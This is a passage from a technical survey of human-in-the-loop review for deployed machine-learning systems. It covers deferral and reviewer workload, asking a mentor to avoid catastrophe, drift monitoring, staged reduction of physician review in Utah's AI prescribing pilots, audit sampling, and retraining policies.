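The operator has to supply the three costs. The frequency of each confidence level and the experts' speed are easier to estimate because the system can observe both without extra queries. The √(*K* × *T*) bound still holds when the system has to learn them. However, Saketos and colleagues note that low-confidence questions may take experts longer. If so, the questions most in need of review would also cause the longest delays.

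Lykouris and Weng likewise assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that the likely harm of each type of post stays the same over time. Their model also treats a post as equally harmful in every period of its life. If people mostly see a post in its first few hours, a delay does more damage than the model predicts.

### Workload limits for each reviewer

Both models treat the reviewers as one pool. An operator with several reviewers also has to decide who gets which input. The usual rules for learning to defer choose the best person for each input separately, so a reviewer who is best at everything gets all the work. A larger penalty for using that reviewer would spread the load, but a fixed penalty cannot account for days off and changing shifts.

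Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assign a whole batch of inputs at once. A model first estimates *p*ᵢⱼ, the probability that decision-maker *j* is right about input *i*. The classifier counts as one of the decision-makers. A solver then looks for the assignment that

maximises the sum of *p*ᵢⱼ over all assigned pairs, with at most *H*ⱼ inputs for reviewer *j* and exactly one decision-maker for each input

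Suppose two fraud alerts arrive, and a senior and a junior analyst have time for one each. The senior analyst is 95% likely to be right about the first alert and 90% about the second. For the junior analyst, the figures are 90% and 60%. If the system handles the alerts in order, the senior analyst gets the first and the junior analyst the second, for an average accuracy of 77.5%. Swapping them raises the average to 90%, because the senior analyst is only slightly more accurate than the junior on the first alert but much more accurate on the second.

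The operator sets the limits *H*ⱼ for each batch, so they can change every day without retraining. The estimates need only one reviewer's decision for each past case, which most companies have on record, but they also need the correct label. Finding the best assignment can take a long time, but in the experiments the solver's results did not improve significantly after 60 seconds.

Alves and colleagues tested the method on artificial bank account applications that were modelled on real ones and had a fraud rate of 1.1%. Nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the alerts, each handling about a tenth. Across the six scenarios, missing a fraud cost 3.5 to 88 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant. The method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average.

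Real analysts may be harder to predict than simulated ones. The equal split also forced the classifier to take a tenth of the alerts whether or not that was the best use of it. Assigning inputs in batches makes the first ones wait for the rest, unless the operator keeps the batches small.

### Inputs that cannot wait

Some inputs need a decision before any reviewer is free. If the decision is reversible, the system can act at once and let the reviewer correct it later, as in Lykouris and Weng's model. As in the earlier forum example, the system should choose the action with the lower expected harm. Suppose a post is 30% likely to break the rules. Leaving it up does 10 units of harm an hour if it breaks them, and hiding it does 1 unit an hour if it doesn't. The expected harm is 3 units an hour for leaving it up and 0.7 for hiding it, so the system should hide the post until the review, even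 though it probably follows the rules.

The value of the review falls with every hour of waiting. If people would see this post for 48 hours, a review after one hour saves an expected 32.90, and a review after 40 hours saves only 5.60. A first-come, first-served queue can therefore waste reviewers' time on posts that hardly anyone will see again. According to Lykouris and Weng, Meta ranks the posts in each of its queues by predicted views, likely severity and the time a review takes.

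If the decision is irreversible, the system needs a safe way to pause. A household robot can stop moving, and a bank can hold a payment. In Saketos and colleagues' queueing model, the cost of waiting can represent any loss the pause causes. Their queue has a limit, though, and when it is full the system has to use the model's answer. If that is unacceptable for some inputs, the operator has to reserve places in the queue for them or have extra reviewers on call.

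The model will therefore have to decide some flagged inputs by itself, which is a reason to keep training it on them. Alves and colleagues object to training the classifier and the deferral rule together because the classifier then becomes weakest on the inputs that normally go to people, and the system does badly whenever those people are unavailable.

A flagged input should leave the queue once the deadline for its decision has passed, unless its label is worth a reviewer's time for training alone.

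## How far the number of queries can fall over time

Each label should make some later query unnecessary, which would shorten reviewers' queues. In active monitoring, the distance monitor did send fewer queries as its runs went on. If the decline continued, the system would eventually stop needing the authority. That is hard to achieve because some inputs are unlike anything the authority has labelled, so existing labels don't help with them, and because changes in the world can make old labels wrong.

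### Asking a mentor to avoid disaster

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies the first problem for systems that can make an irreparable mistake, such as a robotic vehicle that can crash. At each step, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The agent gets no other feedback and never learns how dangerous an action was, because in practice people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

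Each action has a payoff, μ, which is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe if none has happened yet. Over *T* steps,

chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Multiplying the payoffs from each step leaves little room for error. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. Most theory of online learning, in which a system learns while it acts, adds the payoffs instead and requires only that the average loss per step shrink to zero. A system that crashes 100 times in a million steps does very well by this measure.

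Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They require both this entire gap and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer. An agent that meets both conditions is nearly as safe as its mentor, which helps little if the mentor is careless. They suggest avoiding high-stakes applications that lack an almost perfectly safe mentor.

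To ask less often, the agent has to use the answer for one input on another. The paper's key assumption, *local generalisation*, says how far it can do so. If *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action for input *x*, then for any other input *x*′,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x*′

With *L* = 2, copying the mentor's action from an input 0.001 away lowers the chance of getting through the step by at most 0.2 percentage points. The agent doesn't need to know *L*. Without an assumption like this, a single wrong action could be fatal however familiar the input looked. The agent would then have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even when the mentor's behaviour is otherwise easy to learn.

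### Why similarity alone is not enough

The first main result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps has regret approaching 1. This means the mentor is perfectly safe, but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof uses inputs that are numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. Within each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so the agent can't use an answer in one section to infer the safe action in another. Both actions are safe at the borders between sections, which keeps the payoffs consistent with local generalisation. If there are far more sections than queries, the agent has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time.

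The number of sections has to be chosen carefully. With as many sections as steps and *L* = 1, each wrong guess adds so little risk that the agent has about a 60% chance of survival even if every guess is wrong. With fewer sections, each wrong guess adds more risk. Suppose the agent has a million steps, 1,000 queries and about 32,000 sections. An average wrong guess then carries a risk of 8 in a million, and nearly half a million wrong guesses leave the agent with about a 2% chance of survival. With 100 million steps, 10,000 queries and a million sections, the chance of survival is about 4 in a million.

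The theorem rules out a general guarantee that assumes only that similar inputs have similar answers. It doesn't show that any particular deployment will fail, because the construction needs more unrelated exceptions to the mentor's rule the longer the run, and few real mentors follow a rule with a million of them.

### When the agent should ask

The positive result also requires that the agent could learn the mentor's behaviour if mistakes were harmless. Specifically, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies with limited complexity, measured by how many arbitrary patterns of answers the class can fit. For one of the paper's two measures of complexity, the inputs must also be somewhat spread out, so that an adversary cannot pick exact points to trick the agent.

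The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight. At every step it does the following:

1. With a small probability *p*, it asks the mentor whatever the input looks like, then lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. If it did not ask, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks up the action that this candidate proposes.
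3. It finds the most similar stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If even this one is too far away, it asks and stores the answer. Otherwise it acts.

An earlier input is evidence that an action is safe only if the mentor took that same action on it. If a vehicle's candidate policy proposes braking, a nearly identical earlier input on which the mentor accelerated is no evidence that braking is safe.

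The random queries limit how many mistakes the agent makes, because candidates that often disagree with the mentor soon lose their weight. The distance check limits the loss from each mistake, which by local generalisation is at most *L* times the distance limit. In longer runs the number of mistakes grows, but the algorithm uses a stricter distance limit, and the loss from each mistake falls fast enough for the total to approach zero. The distance check also can't lead to endless queries, because each stored answer makes a patch of the input space familiar for one action, and a bounded space has room for a limited number of patches. The full proof needs a more careful count, because two neighbouring inputs can both lead to queries if the proposed actions differ.

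When a single number describes each input, a run of a million steps has *p* = 0.1 and a distance limit of 0.0001. A run of 64 million steps has *p* = 0.05 and a limit about sixteen times smaller, because a longer run has more chances to fail. The thresholds in Lukina and colleagues' monitor can only rise. That may be acceptable when someone can correct a missed error later, but it is the wrong direction for a vehicle.

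The guarantee improves very slowly when inputs have many features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the query rate shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(4*n*+2)) for *n* features, and the bound on regret in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)). The table shows how much longer a run must be to halve each bound.

| Features per input | To halve the query rate | To halve the regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 times | 8 times |
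| 2 | 1,024 times | 32 times |
| 5 | 4.2 million times | 2,048 times |
| 10 | 4.4 trillion times | 2.1 million times |

These are worst-case upper bounds, and a system whose inputs resemble those it has already seen could need far fewer queries. But an image classifier works with dozens of features even after compression. For such a system, the theorem shows that self-sufficiency is possible in principle but does not guarantee it within a product's lifetime.

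### Earning a reward as well as staying safe

Operators want an agent to perform its task as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where some actions cannot be undone and nobody resets the agent after a failure.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of an agent choosing between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes them, so no algorithm can guarantee a good outcome without help. Some earlier theory avoids the problem by judging the agent only from its current position. An agent that chose the bad action then counts as a success, because all its remaining options are equally poor. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total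 reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an early disaster counts against the agent at every later step.

The proof starts with any algorithm that learns well when it sees the right answer at every step, and converts it into one that sees the answer only when it asks. Adding queries in unfamiliar situations gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The last step shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, so no further change is needed. Roughly, if the guarantee holds for every possible danger, the agent must act so much like the mentor that it ends up in similarly good situations.

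Both total regret and the number of queries then grow more slowly than the number of steps. Halving the bound on average regret still takes a much longer run when there are more features: 16 times as long with one feature and about 4 million times as long with ten.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) combined asking for help with Bayesian inference. A Bayesian agent starts with a range of theories about its environment, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. It can ask for help when the theories that still look likely disagree about what is safe. It can also use a well-supported theory to judge an input unlike any it has seen, whereas an agent that relies on distance has to ask. But the true theory, or a close approximation, has to be among those the agent started with, and updating the probabilities can take far too much computation in a complex environment. Plaut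 and colleagues also point out that the reward guarantees in this line of work measure the agent's performance only from its current position.

The Bayesian approach, unlike theirs, can produce an agent that eventually outperforms its mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. They credit Kosoy (2019) with the proof, which covers a finite number of situations and theories.

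### When the right answers change

In all this work, the mentor follows a fixed policy, so the right action for a familiar input stays the same even when new kinds of input turn up. In deployment, the right action may change. For example, if a forum tightens its rules on medical advice, the posts look the same as they did the day before, so the classifier's confidence and the monitor's distances don't change. But some of the classifier's answers are now wrong, and only new labels can reveal these errors.

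*MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021) uses an expert's labels to track a deployed model's accuracy, without changing individual predictions. It estimates current accuracy as the share of the last *n* labeled inputs that the model predicted correctly. The main decision in the method is how many inputs, *k*, to let pass between queries.

It sets *k* from an anomaly score. In most of the experiments, the score came from a statistical test that compared the model's latest 75 confidence scores with the 75 before them. The method ranks the current score among all earlier ones, and the more unusual it is, the sooner the next query comes. The query budget fixes the shortest interval allowed. The longest depends on how wrong the estimate may be:

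√(log(2/*ε*) / (2*n*)) + ½ × *n* × *k* × *Δ* ≤ tolerated error

The first term covers chance error in a sample of *n* labels, where *ε* is the operator's risk tolerance. The second covers error from out-of-date labels, where *Δ* is the most that accuracy can change from one input to the next. The average label in the sample is about *n* × *k*/2 inputs old.

If a model receives 10,000 inputs a day and its accuracy changes by at most one percentage point a day, *Δ* is 0.000001. With *n* = 200 and a tolerated error of *ε* = 0.1, chance error accounts for 0.087. With the remaining 0.013, the operator can request one label about every 135 inputs, or 74 labels a day. If the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above 75%, and the latest estimate is 95%, the tolerated error rises to 0.2. The operator then needs only one label about every 1,135 inputs, or 9 labels a day.

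Under drift, a system keeps needing labels if its operator wants a worst-case guarantee on the accuracy estimate. If accuracy can change by at most *Δ* per input, it takes at least *ε*/*Δ* inputs to move by *ε*. Measuring accuracy to within *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε*² labels, which must all arrive within that window. The share of inputs to label is therefore on the order of *Δ*/*ε*³, so halving the tolerated error takes eight times as many labels. This share does not fall over time if the world keeps changing at the same speed.

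Ginart and colleagues proved that no policy has a better worst case than MLDemon, apart from logarithmic factors. Requesting labels at regular intervals does equally well in the worst case, so the anomaly score saves labels only in more typical conditions. As the forum's change of rules shows, a policy that requests labels only when the score is high has no useful worst-case guarantee, however good the anomaly detector.

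The three policies were compared on eight streams of data, including an email inbox, rainfall in Australia, and photographs in which more and more people wore masks. When labels were scarce, MLDemon's average error was about 20% lower than the anomaly-only policy's for the same number of labels. Across the eight streams and three measures of error, MLDemon had the best overall trade-off between labels and error in 19 of 24 comparisons. If each label costs as much as the largest possible error, MLDemon's combined cost of queries and errors averaged 0.101, compared with 0.127 for the anomaly-only policy and 0.171 for querying at regular intervals.

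The anomaly-only policy sometimes did slightly better than MLDemon when the scores were very informative, because MLDemon keeps making some routine checks that turn out to be unnecessary. Those checks still seem worth making, since an operator can't tell in advance which changes the scores will miss. The experiments assumed an expert who answers at once and is always right. The theory also assumes gradual change, but a new rule can take effect overnight.

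### Withdrawing review in stages

An operator can also ignore confidence altogether and reduce review on a schedule. Utah began such a trial on 5 October 2026 with Nolla Health, a company whose AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. ABC News, in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quotes the company's description of three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
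- Up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation, meaning that a clinician has taken over.

Accounts of Utah's pilot differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

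Full review can catch errors that no monitor would flag, such as a confident prescription for a condition that only looks like acne, and it shows how often such errors happen. For example, an earlier Utah pilot run by Doctronic uses an AI to decide whether to renew existing prescriptions, and physicians reviewed both the cases it escalated and the ones it did not. TechTarget reports in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that the AI escalated 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 69% of those escalations appropriate. The AI recommended renewal for the other 72%, and in 9% of these the physician wanted more information first.

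Out of 1,000 requests, physicians would therefore see a reason to look more closely at 193 of the escalated cases and 65 of the others. The table shows how many of these 258 they would find under different rules.

| What physicians review | Reviews | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | 1,000 | 258 |
| Escalated requests only | 280 | 193 |
| Escalated requests and a random 10% of the rest | 352 | about 200 |
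| A random 10% of all requests | 100 | about 26 |

Escalated requests yield far more cases per review than random checks do. But only reviewing the other 720 requests revealed that the AI's own flags miss about a quarter of the cases. The random 10% adds only six or seven cases, so it is useful mainly for estimating how many the flags miss. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a similar plan for this pilot, with full review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then random checks of about 10%.

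The 65 cases are not necessarily errors. Wanting another laboratory result is a mild form of disagreement, and according to the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that no disagreement in the first three months was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. These physicians also relied on information the AI had gathered, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

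A schedule based on a count of patients can easily miss rare harm. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. If none of the first 500 does, the upper limit is 0.6%. A mistake that harms one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of harming none of the first 500.

The 95% agreement target is also hard to measure with only 100 patients. Nolla Health reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. If each patient has one prescription, an AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would miss the target about 21% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% would meet it about 18% of the time.

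In the last stage, a prescription that leads to no side effect or escalation has only a 10% chance of review. Random checks at that rate can find recurring problems, since a mistake that happens 29 times has a 95% chance of being caught at least once, but they will probably miss a mistake that happens only once. By the time of a review, the patients will already have used the treatment, perhaps for weeks. That delay is tolerable for mild acne creams, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that clinicians take over when patients don't improve or need other kinds of medicine. Review after the fact is too late for the irreparable mistakes that Plaut and colleagues study.

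The schedule also depends on the AI and its patients staying much the same. According to TechTarget, the health policy scholar Michelle Mello has warned that vendors may significantly change an AI tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it first received. If the company replaces its model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews provide little evidence about the new one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which it signed with the company, requires all parties to approve changes to the safety protocol in writing. This gives the state an opportunity to demand that full review start again.

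A fixed percentage is a poor way to watch for slower changes. With 100 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample contains ten cases, and a single disagreement moves the measured agreement by ten points. With 100,000 a month, it contains 10,000 cases, far more than needed to detect a drop from 96% to 92%. MLDemon's formula supports this. If twice as many patients use the service while medicine changes at the same speed, *Δ* per prescription halves, and the number of labels needed each month stays the same.

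## How the labels feed back into training

MLDemon uses an expert's labels only to measure a model's accuracy. An operator can also use labels to change the system, and some changes need far fewer labels than others.

### What a new label can change

One label can be enough to move a flag threshold, as each false alarm does in active monitoring. One is also enough to fill a gap in a knowledge base, if a support agent reports that no article covers a customer's question and someone then writes the article. Recalibrating a score takes more labels, since even 200 in a score band give its error rate only to within about seven percentage points, as the earlier example showed. Adding a class took 30 labels in Kaymak and colleagues' system and about 300 in Lukina and colleagues' framework for handwritten digits.

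Retraining a small model on top of a large, fixed one is also fast. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that suggests the order in which a hiring committee should read applicants' CVs. A fixed language model turns each CV into a list of numbers, and a small model learns preferences from the committee's labels, retraining in under a second after each one. On artificial CVs, the ranking was almost as good after 24 labels as after 120 (a correlation with the true order of 0.950 compared with 0.954).

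The tool also sorts the CVs into four priority levels, using fixed cut-offs on the small model's score. Agreement between these levels and the true ones rose to 0.924 after 60 labels, then fell to 0.869 after 120, although the ranking was no worse. The model had become more confident, so more CVs scored past the cut-offs. A monitor that flags every prediction below 90% confidence also uses a fixed cut-off, so an operator should reset it after each retraining.

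A system can also use labels to choose among several models. In a test on a stream of images, *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) used about 71 of 393 labels to choose between sets of predictions, and all 393 to train a correction to the classifier's scores. Accuracy rose from 59.7% to 72.6%. A policy that trained an equally good correction but made worse choices between the sets of predictions reached 65.9%.

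Retraining a larger model can take thousands of labels, and more labels do not always help. At the software company SAP, two people continually correct a model that sorts users' comments into ten topics. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (Loop, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labelled set has grown from 2,756 comments to 8,757. The model's F1 is 0.82 for licensing, which has 324 labelled comments, but only 0.64 for usability, which has 2,656, probably because complaints about usability vary more in wording. Switching to a newer method of turning text into numbers raised the overall F1 by about 25% with no new labels.

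It helps to find out which part of a system is failing before changing any of it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* for a customer-service system that searches for help articles, ranks them and has a language model choose an answer. The right article was among the top 50 search results for 96.8% of test questions, but the ranking model put it first for only 56.3%. Using a different language model changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point. The developers therefore used their labels to retrain the ranking model.

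### Measuring accuracy when most inputs have no label

In the earlier example, a model classifies 10,000 inputs a day and makes 500 errors, 300 of them among the 600 flagged inputs. An operator who has labels only for the flagged inputs would estimate the model's accuracy at 50%, although it is 95%. Collecting more of these labels would make the estimate more precise without removing its bias.

Lenders have the opposite problem, because they see repayment outcomes only for the loans they approve. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which every label the decision-maker sees is positive, so the labels contain no information about the cases it turned away.

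A random audit corrects the bias. If the authority also labels 1% of the 9,400 unflagged inputs, that adds 94 labels, or 47 minutes of work. About two of them will reveal errors. Each audited input had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so it stands for 100 inputs:

estimated errors = 300 + 2 × 100 = 500

This gives the correct error rate of 5%, but with a wide margin. With only two errors in 94 labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 700 unflagged errors, or an overall error rate between 3.2% and 10%. On about 13% of days the audit would find no errors, and the estimate would be 3%. Ten days of audits would narrow the range to between 4.2% and 6.1%, if nothing changed during that time.

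A wrong audit label also counts 100 times. If the authority is right on 90% of the audited inputs, about nine of the 92 correct predictions will look like errors, and the operator will estimate 1,100 unflagged errors instead of 200. A second reviewer should therefore check every audited input on which the authority and the model disagree, which is only about 11 inputs a day.

The operator can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by choosing inputs differently. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, explain that the best probability of labelling an input is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. When the operator is counting errors, that is the square root of the error rate, or 0.71 for flagged inputs and 0.15 for the rest. For the most precise estimate, the operator would label flagged inputs at about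 five times the rate of unflagged ones, rather than 100 times. With the same 694 labels a day, about 160 would go to flagged inputs and 530 to the others, and the standard error of the estimate would fall from 1.4 percentage points to 0.6. But about 440 flagged inputs would go uncorrected, so the operator has to weigh the added precision against those lost corrections.

This kind of selection can backfire when confidence scores are poor. If the system gives an input a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, a single unexpected error there adds ten percentage points to the estimated error rate. In a test on survey data about a presidential candidate, selection by a poorly calibrated model gave less precise estimates than choosing people at random. The researchers' remedy is to mix the two approaches, for example with

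selection probability = (1 − *ρ*) × selective probability + *ρ* × uniform probability

The method sets *ρ* to make the estimate as precise as possible while allowing for mistakes in the confidence scores. It did better than either approach alone in the survey test.

### Weighting the training examples

Training on the flagged inputs alone has a similar problem, because they are not typical of the inputs the model will see. When Mohammadi and colleagues had their tool request labels for the CVs it was least sure about, only 22 of 120 labelled CVs came from suitable candidates, compared with about 60 when the CVs were chosen at random. The ranking was also worse (0.910 compared with 0.954), although part of that gap came from how the tool combined its scores.

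An operator who keeps only the answers that reviewers approved gets a set that is unrepresentative in a different way, because it consists of cases the model already handles well. In simulations from *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026), a model trained on 3,342 approved answers scored 0.905, while one trained on 1,800 full labels scored 0.924.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, corrected for selection during training with the weights that the audit uses. Their algorithm handles each new input in three steps:

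1. It sets a probability *p* of querying the input, based on the input and the labels so far.
2. It queries the authority with that probability. If it gets a label, it stores the example with a weight of 1/*p*.
3. It picks the classifier with the lowest weighted loss on all the stored examples.

Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that the algorithm eventually finds the best available classifier if *p* never falls below a fixed minimum. The minimum matters because weights cannot make up for labels that nobody collected. Cohn and colleagues' network, for example, never queried the triangle it had wrongly ruled out.

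When the minimum is low, the algorithm can need far more labels than ordinary training. In the worst case it needs 2/*p*² times as many, which is 200 times for a minimum of 0.1 and 20,000 times for 0.01. Beygelzimer and colleagues' main version avoids this by basing *p* on disagreement among the remaining classifiers, much as DeSalvo and colleagues' method does. That version never needs many more labels than ordinary training, and often needs far fewer. The number of queries still grows with the length of the stream, at a rate that depends on the best classifier's error rate.

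In the 10,000-input example, each flagged input would have a weight of 1 and each audited input a weight of 100. The audited inputs would then count as much as all 9,400 unflagged ones, but the model would still train on only 94 different unflagged examples. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) makes the general point that weighted data may match the full population even though the unweighted data do not.

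Weighting the examples may not help neural networks at all. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) found in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that weighting improved linear regression, where every example affects the whole line, but networks that classified images of handwritten digits or clothing did about the same or slightly worse. They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel out. A network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its errors look too rare, while a training set full of hard examples makes them look too common. Weighting removes only the second bias.

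*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation on a type of network that fits its training examples less closely. Weighting should have helped these networks but did not, so the explanation may be incomplete. Weights are still useful for measuring accuracy, where Farquhar and colleagues see little downside to using them. An operator training a neural network would have to try it with and without weights and compare the results on separate test data.

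*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends these weights to measurements based on pairs or groups of examples, such as how often a model ranks a positive example above a negative one. It also extends them to training models on such measurements.

### When to retrain

An operator can retrain on a fixed schedule, when measured accuracy drops, or after a set number of labels, as Lukina and colleagues' framework does for new classes. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a schedule with two kinds of trigger in 3,933 simulated runs. One kind started retraining when recent errors passed a threshold, and the other when a statistical test detected a change in the error rate. Each run allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the correct answers began to change.

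| How the answers changed | Schedule | Error threshold | Statistical test | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradually | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Back and forth | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The schedule did best for sudden and gradual changes. The error threshold often reacted to chance fluctuations and used up most of its retrainings before anything had changed. The statistical test often missed gradual changes. The triggers did better than the schedule when the answers changed back and forth, but that difference could be due to chance.

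Dasari also tested a model that adjusted its weights slightly after every label. None of the retraining rules made a practical difference for this model, because it had already adapted. It was a simple linear model, and a large neural network might behave differently.

All these tests assume that the true label of every input arrives immediately. With selective feedback, a retraining trigger has to rely on far fewer labels. In the audit example, a rule that retrained whenever the day's estimated error rate reached 7% would do so on about one day in seven even if nothing had changed. This strengthens the case for retraining on a schedule. But nobody has shown how well label-by-label updates work when only flagged inputs have labels and those labels arrive late from a queue.

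The right retraining interval depends on how quickly conditions change. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) reports that, at one manufacturer, retraining after every 100 batches barely helped, while retraining after every five cut out-of-range predictions by about 80%. The interval also has to be longer than the time needed to train and release a model. In Dasari's simulations, when this took 520 steps and retraining was scheduled every 500, the system skipped every second retraining.

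Retraining also has a cost. Suppose an error costs 20, and retraining would lower the error rate by one percentage point. On 10,000 inputs a day, that saves 2,000 a day, so a retraining that costs 6,000 pays for itself in three days and is not worth doing if the new model will be out of date in two. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, base the decision on forecasts of how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be. Their method had lower total costs than existing ones on seven datasets. They also found that methods that retrain after every detected change retrain far too often when retraining is expensive.

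### Forgetting, and checking a model before release

A model trained only on new labels can lose accuracy on older kinds of input. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in an Airbnb system that suggests replies to customer-support agents. Training on a mixture of old and new labels, instead of new ones alone, raised the precision of the system's article search by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones.

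The operator also needs test data that the model has never trained on, which should include unflagged inputs. Some can come from the random audit if the operator keeps part of its labels out of the training set. Checking for forgetting requires a separate test of older skills. Wu and colleagues trained their ranking model on 492 labelled questions and then tested it on a general benchmark, where its average score rose slightly, from 66.1 to 66.6.

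They also held out 200 customer sessions for a final test. On these, the retrained model ranked the right article first in 79.2% of cases, up from 69.4%, but the share of sessions the whole system handled correctly rose only from 86.5% to 88.5%, or about four sessions. Testing the ranking model alone would have made the update look much more effective.

A final check that needs few labels is to run the old and new models on the same inputs and label only those where they disagree. If they disagree on 300 of a day's 10,000 inputs, those 300 labels are enough to tell which model was more accurate that day, because the other 9,700 inputs affect both models' accuracy equally.

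### Airbnb's pilot with support agents

In Airbnb's pilot, 40 agents labelled more than 5,000 customer-support cases during their normal work, at about 11 cases a day each. The system showed an agent two suggested replies, and the agent marked which was better, whether they would use it and why, which help articles were relevant, and what information was missing. Updating the models took weeks in the pilot, compared with three months when Airbnb collected such labels separately from live work.

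The table compares the original models with models trained on each kind of label. Recall is the share of relevant articles that appeared in the top 75 results, and precision is the share of the top eight that were relevant.

| | Original | Labels collected separately | Labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Accuracy of citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
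| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |

Before training, a language model removed labels that looked inconsistent with what the agent had done, and examples that did not follow the system's instructions. It discarded 14.3% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. Without this filter, recall was 0.670, precision 0.394 and citation accuracy 0.112, the same as with labels collected separately. Filtering may therefore have mattered at least as much as collecting the labels during live work. The test cases also came from the pilot, which may have favoured models trained on its labels.

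Zhao and colleagues tested the timing of the labels on about 2,000 further cases. Agents identified missing information more reliably during the conversation than afterwards (76.5% vs. 63.9% agreement with reviewers). Timing made almost no difference for the other labels, so agents could add those after replying to the customer.

The agents labelled ordinary cases as well as ones that a monitor had flagged. The pilot therefore shows that labels from daily work can improve a deployed system, but it does not show how well a system learns from flagged inputs alone. Zhao and colleagues propose that future versions concentrate on uncertain cases and correct for this selection by weighting each label by 1 divided by the probability that its case was selected.

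### Revising written rules

Operators can also use errors to correct explicit rules. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system at a large Chinese logistics company that approves or rejects appeals over liability for damaged parcels. Its developers extracted 62 written rules from records of two experts at work, then improved them by studying errors.

The method groups errors by whether a rule is missing, a rule is wrong, or two rules conflict. Each cause gets one correction, which the developers test on old cases before accepting. After deployment, five similar errors are enough to start a revision, which usually changes one or two rules. Someone who understands why those five cases went wrong can write a rule that covers many others, whereas five examples would rarely be enough to retrain a large model.

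One early rule rejected appeals that had a certain liability code. Accuracy then fell from 90% to 70% in one round of testing, because the company's software displays the current code, which the reviewer may have changed while deciding the case. A new rule to rely on the reviewer's words instead of the code brought accuracy back to 90%. Each round had only 10 to 20 cases, so two to four more errors could cause a fall of that size.

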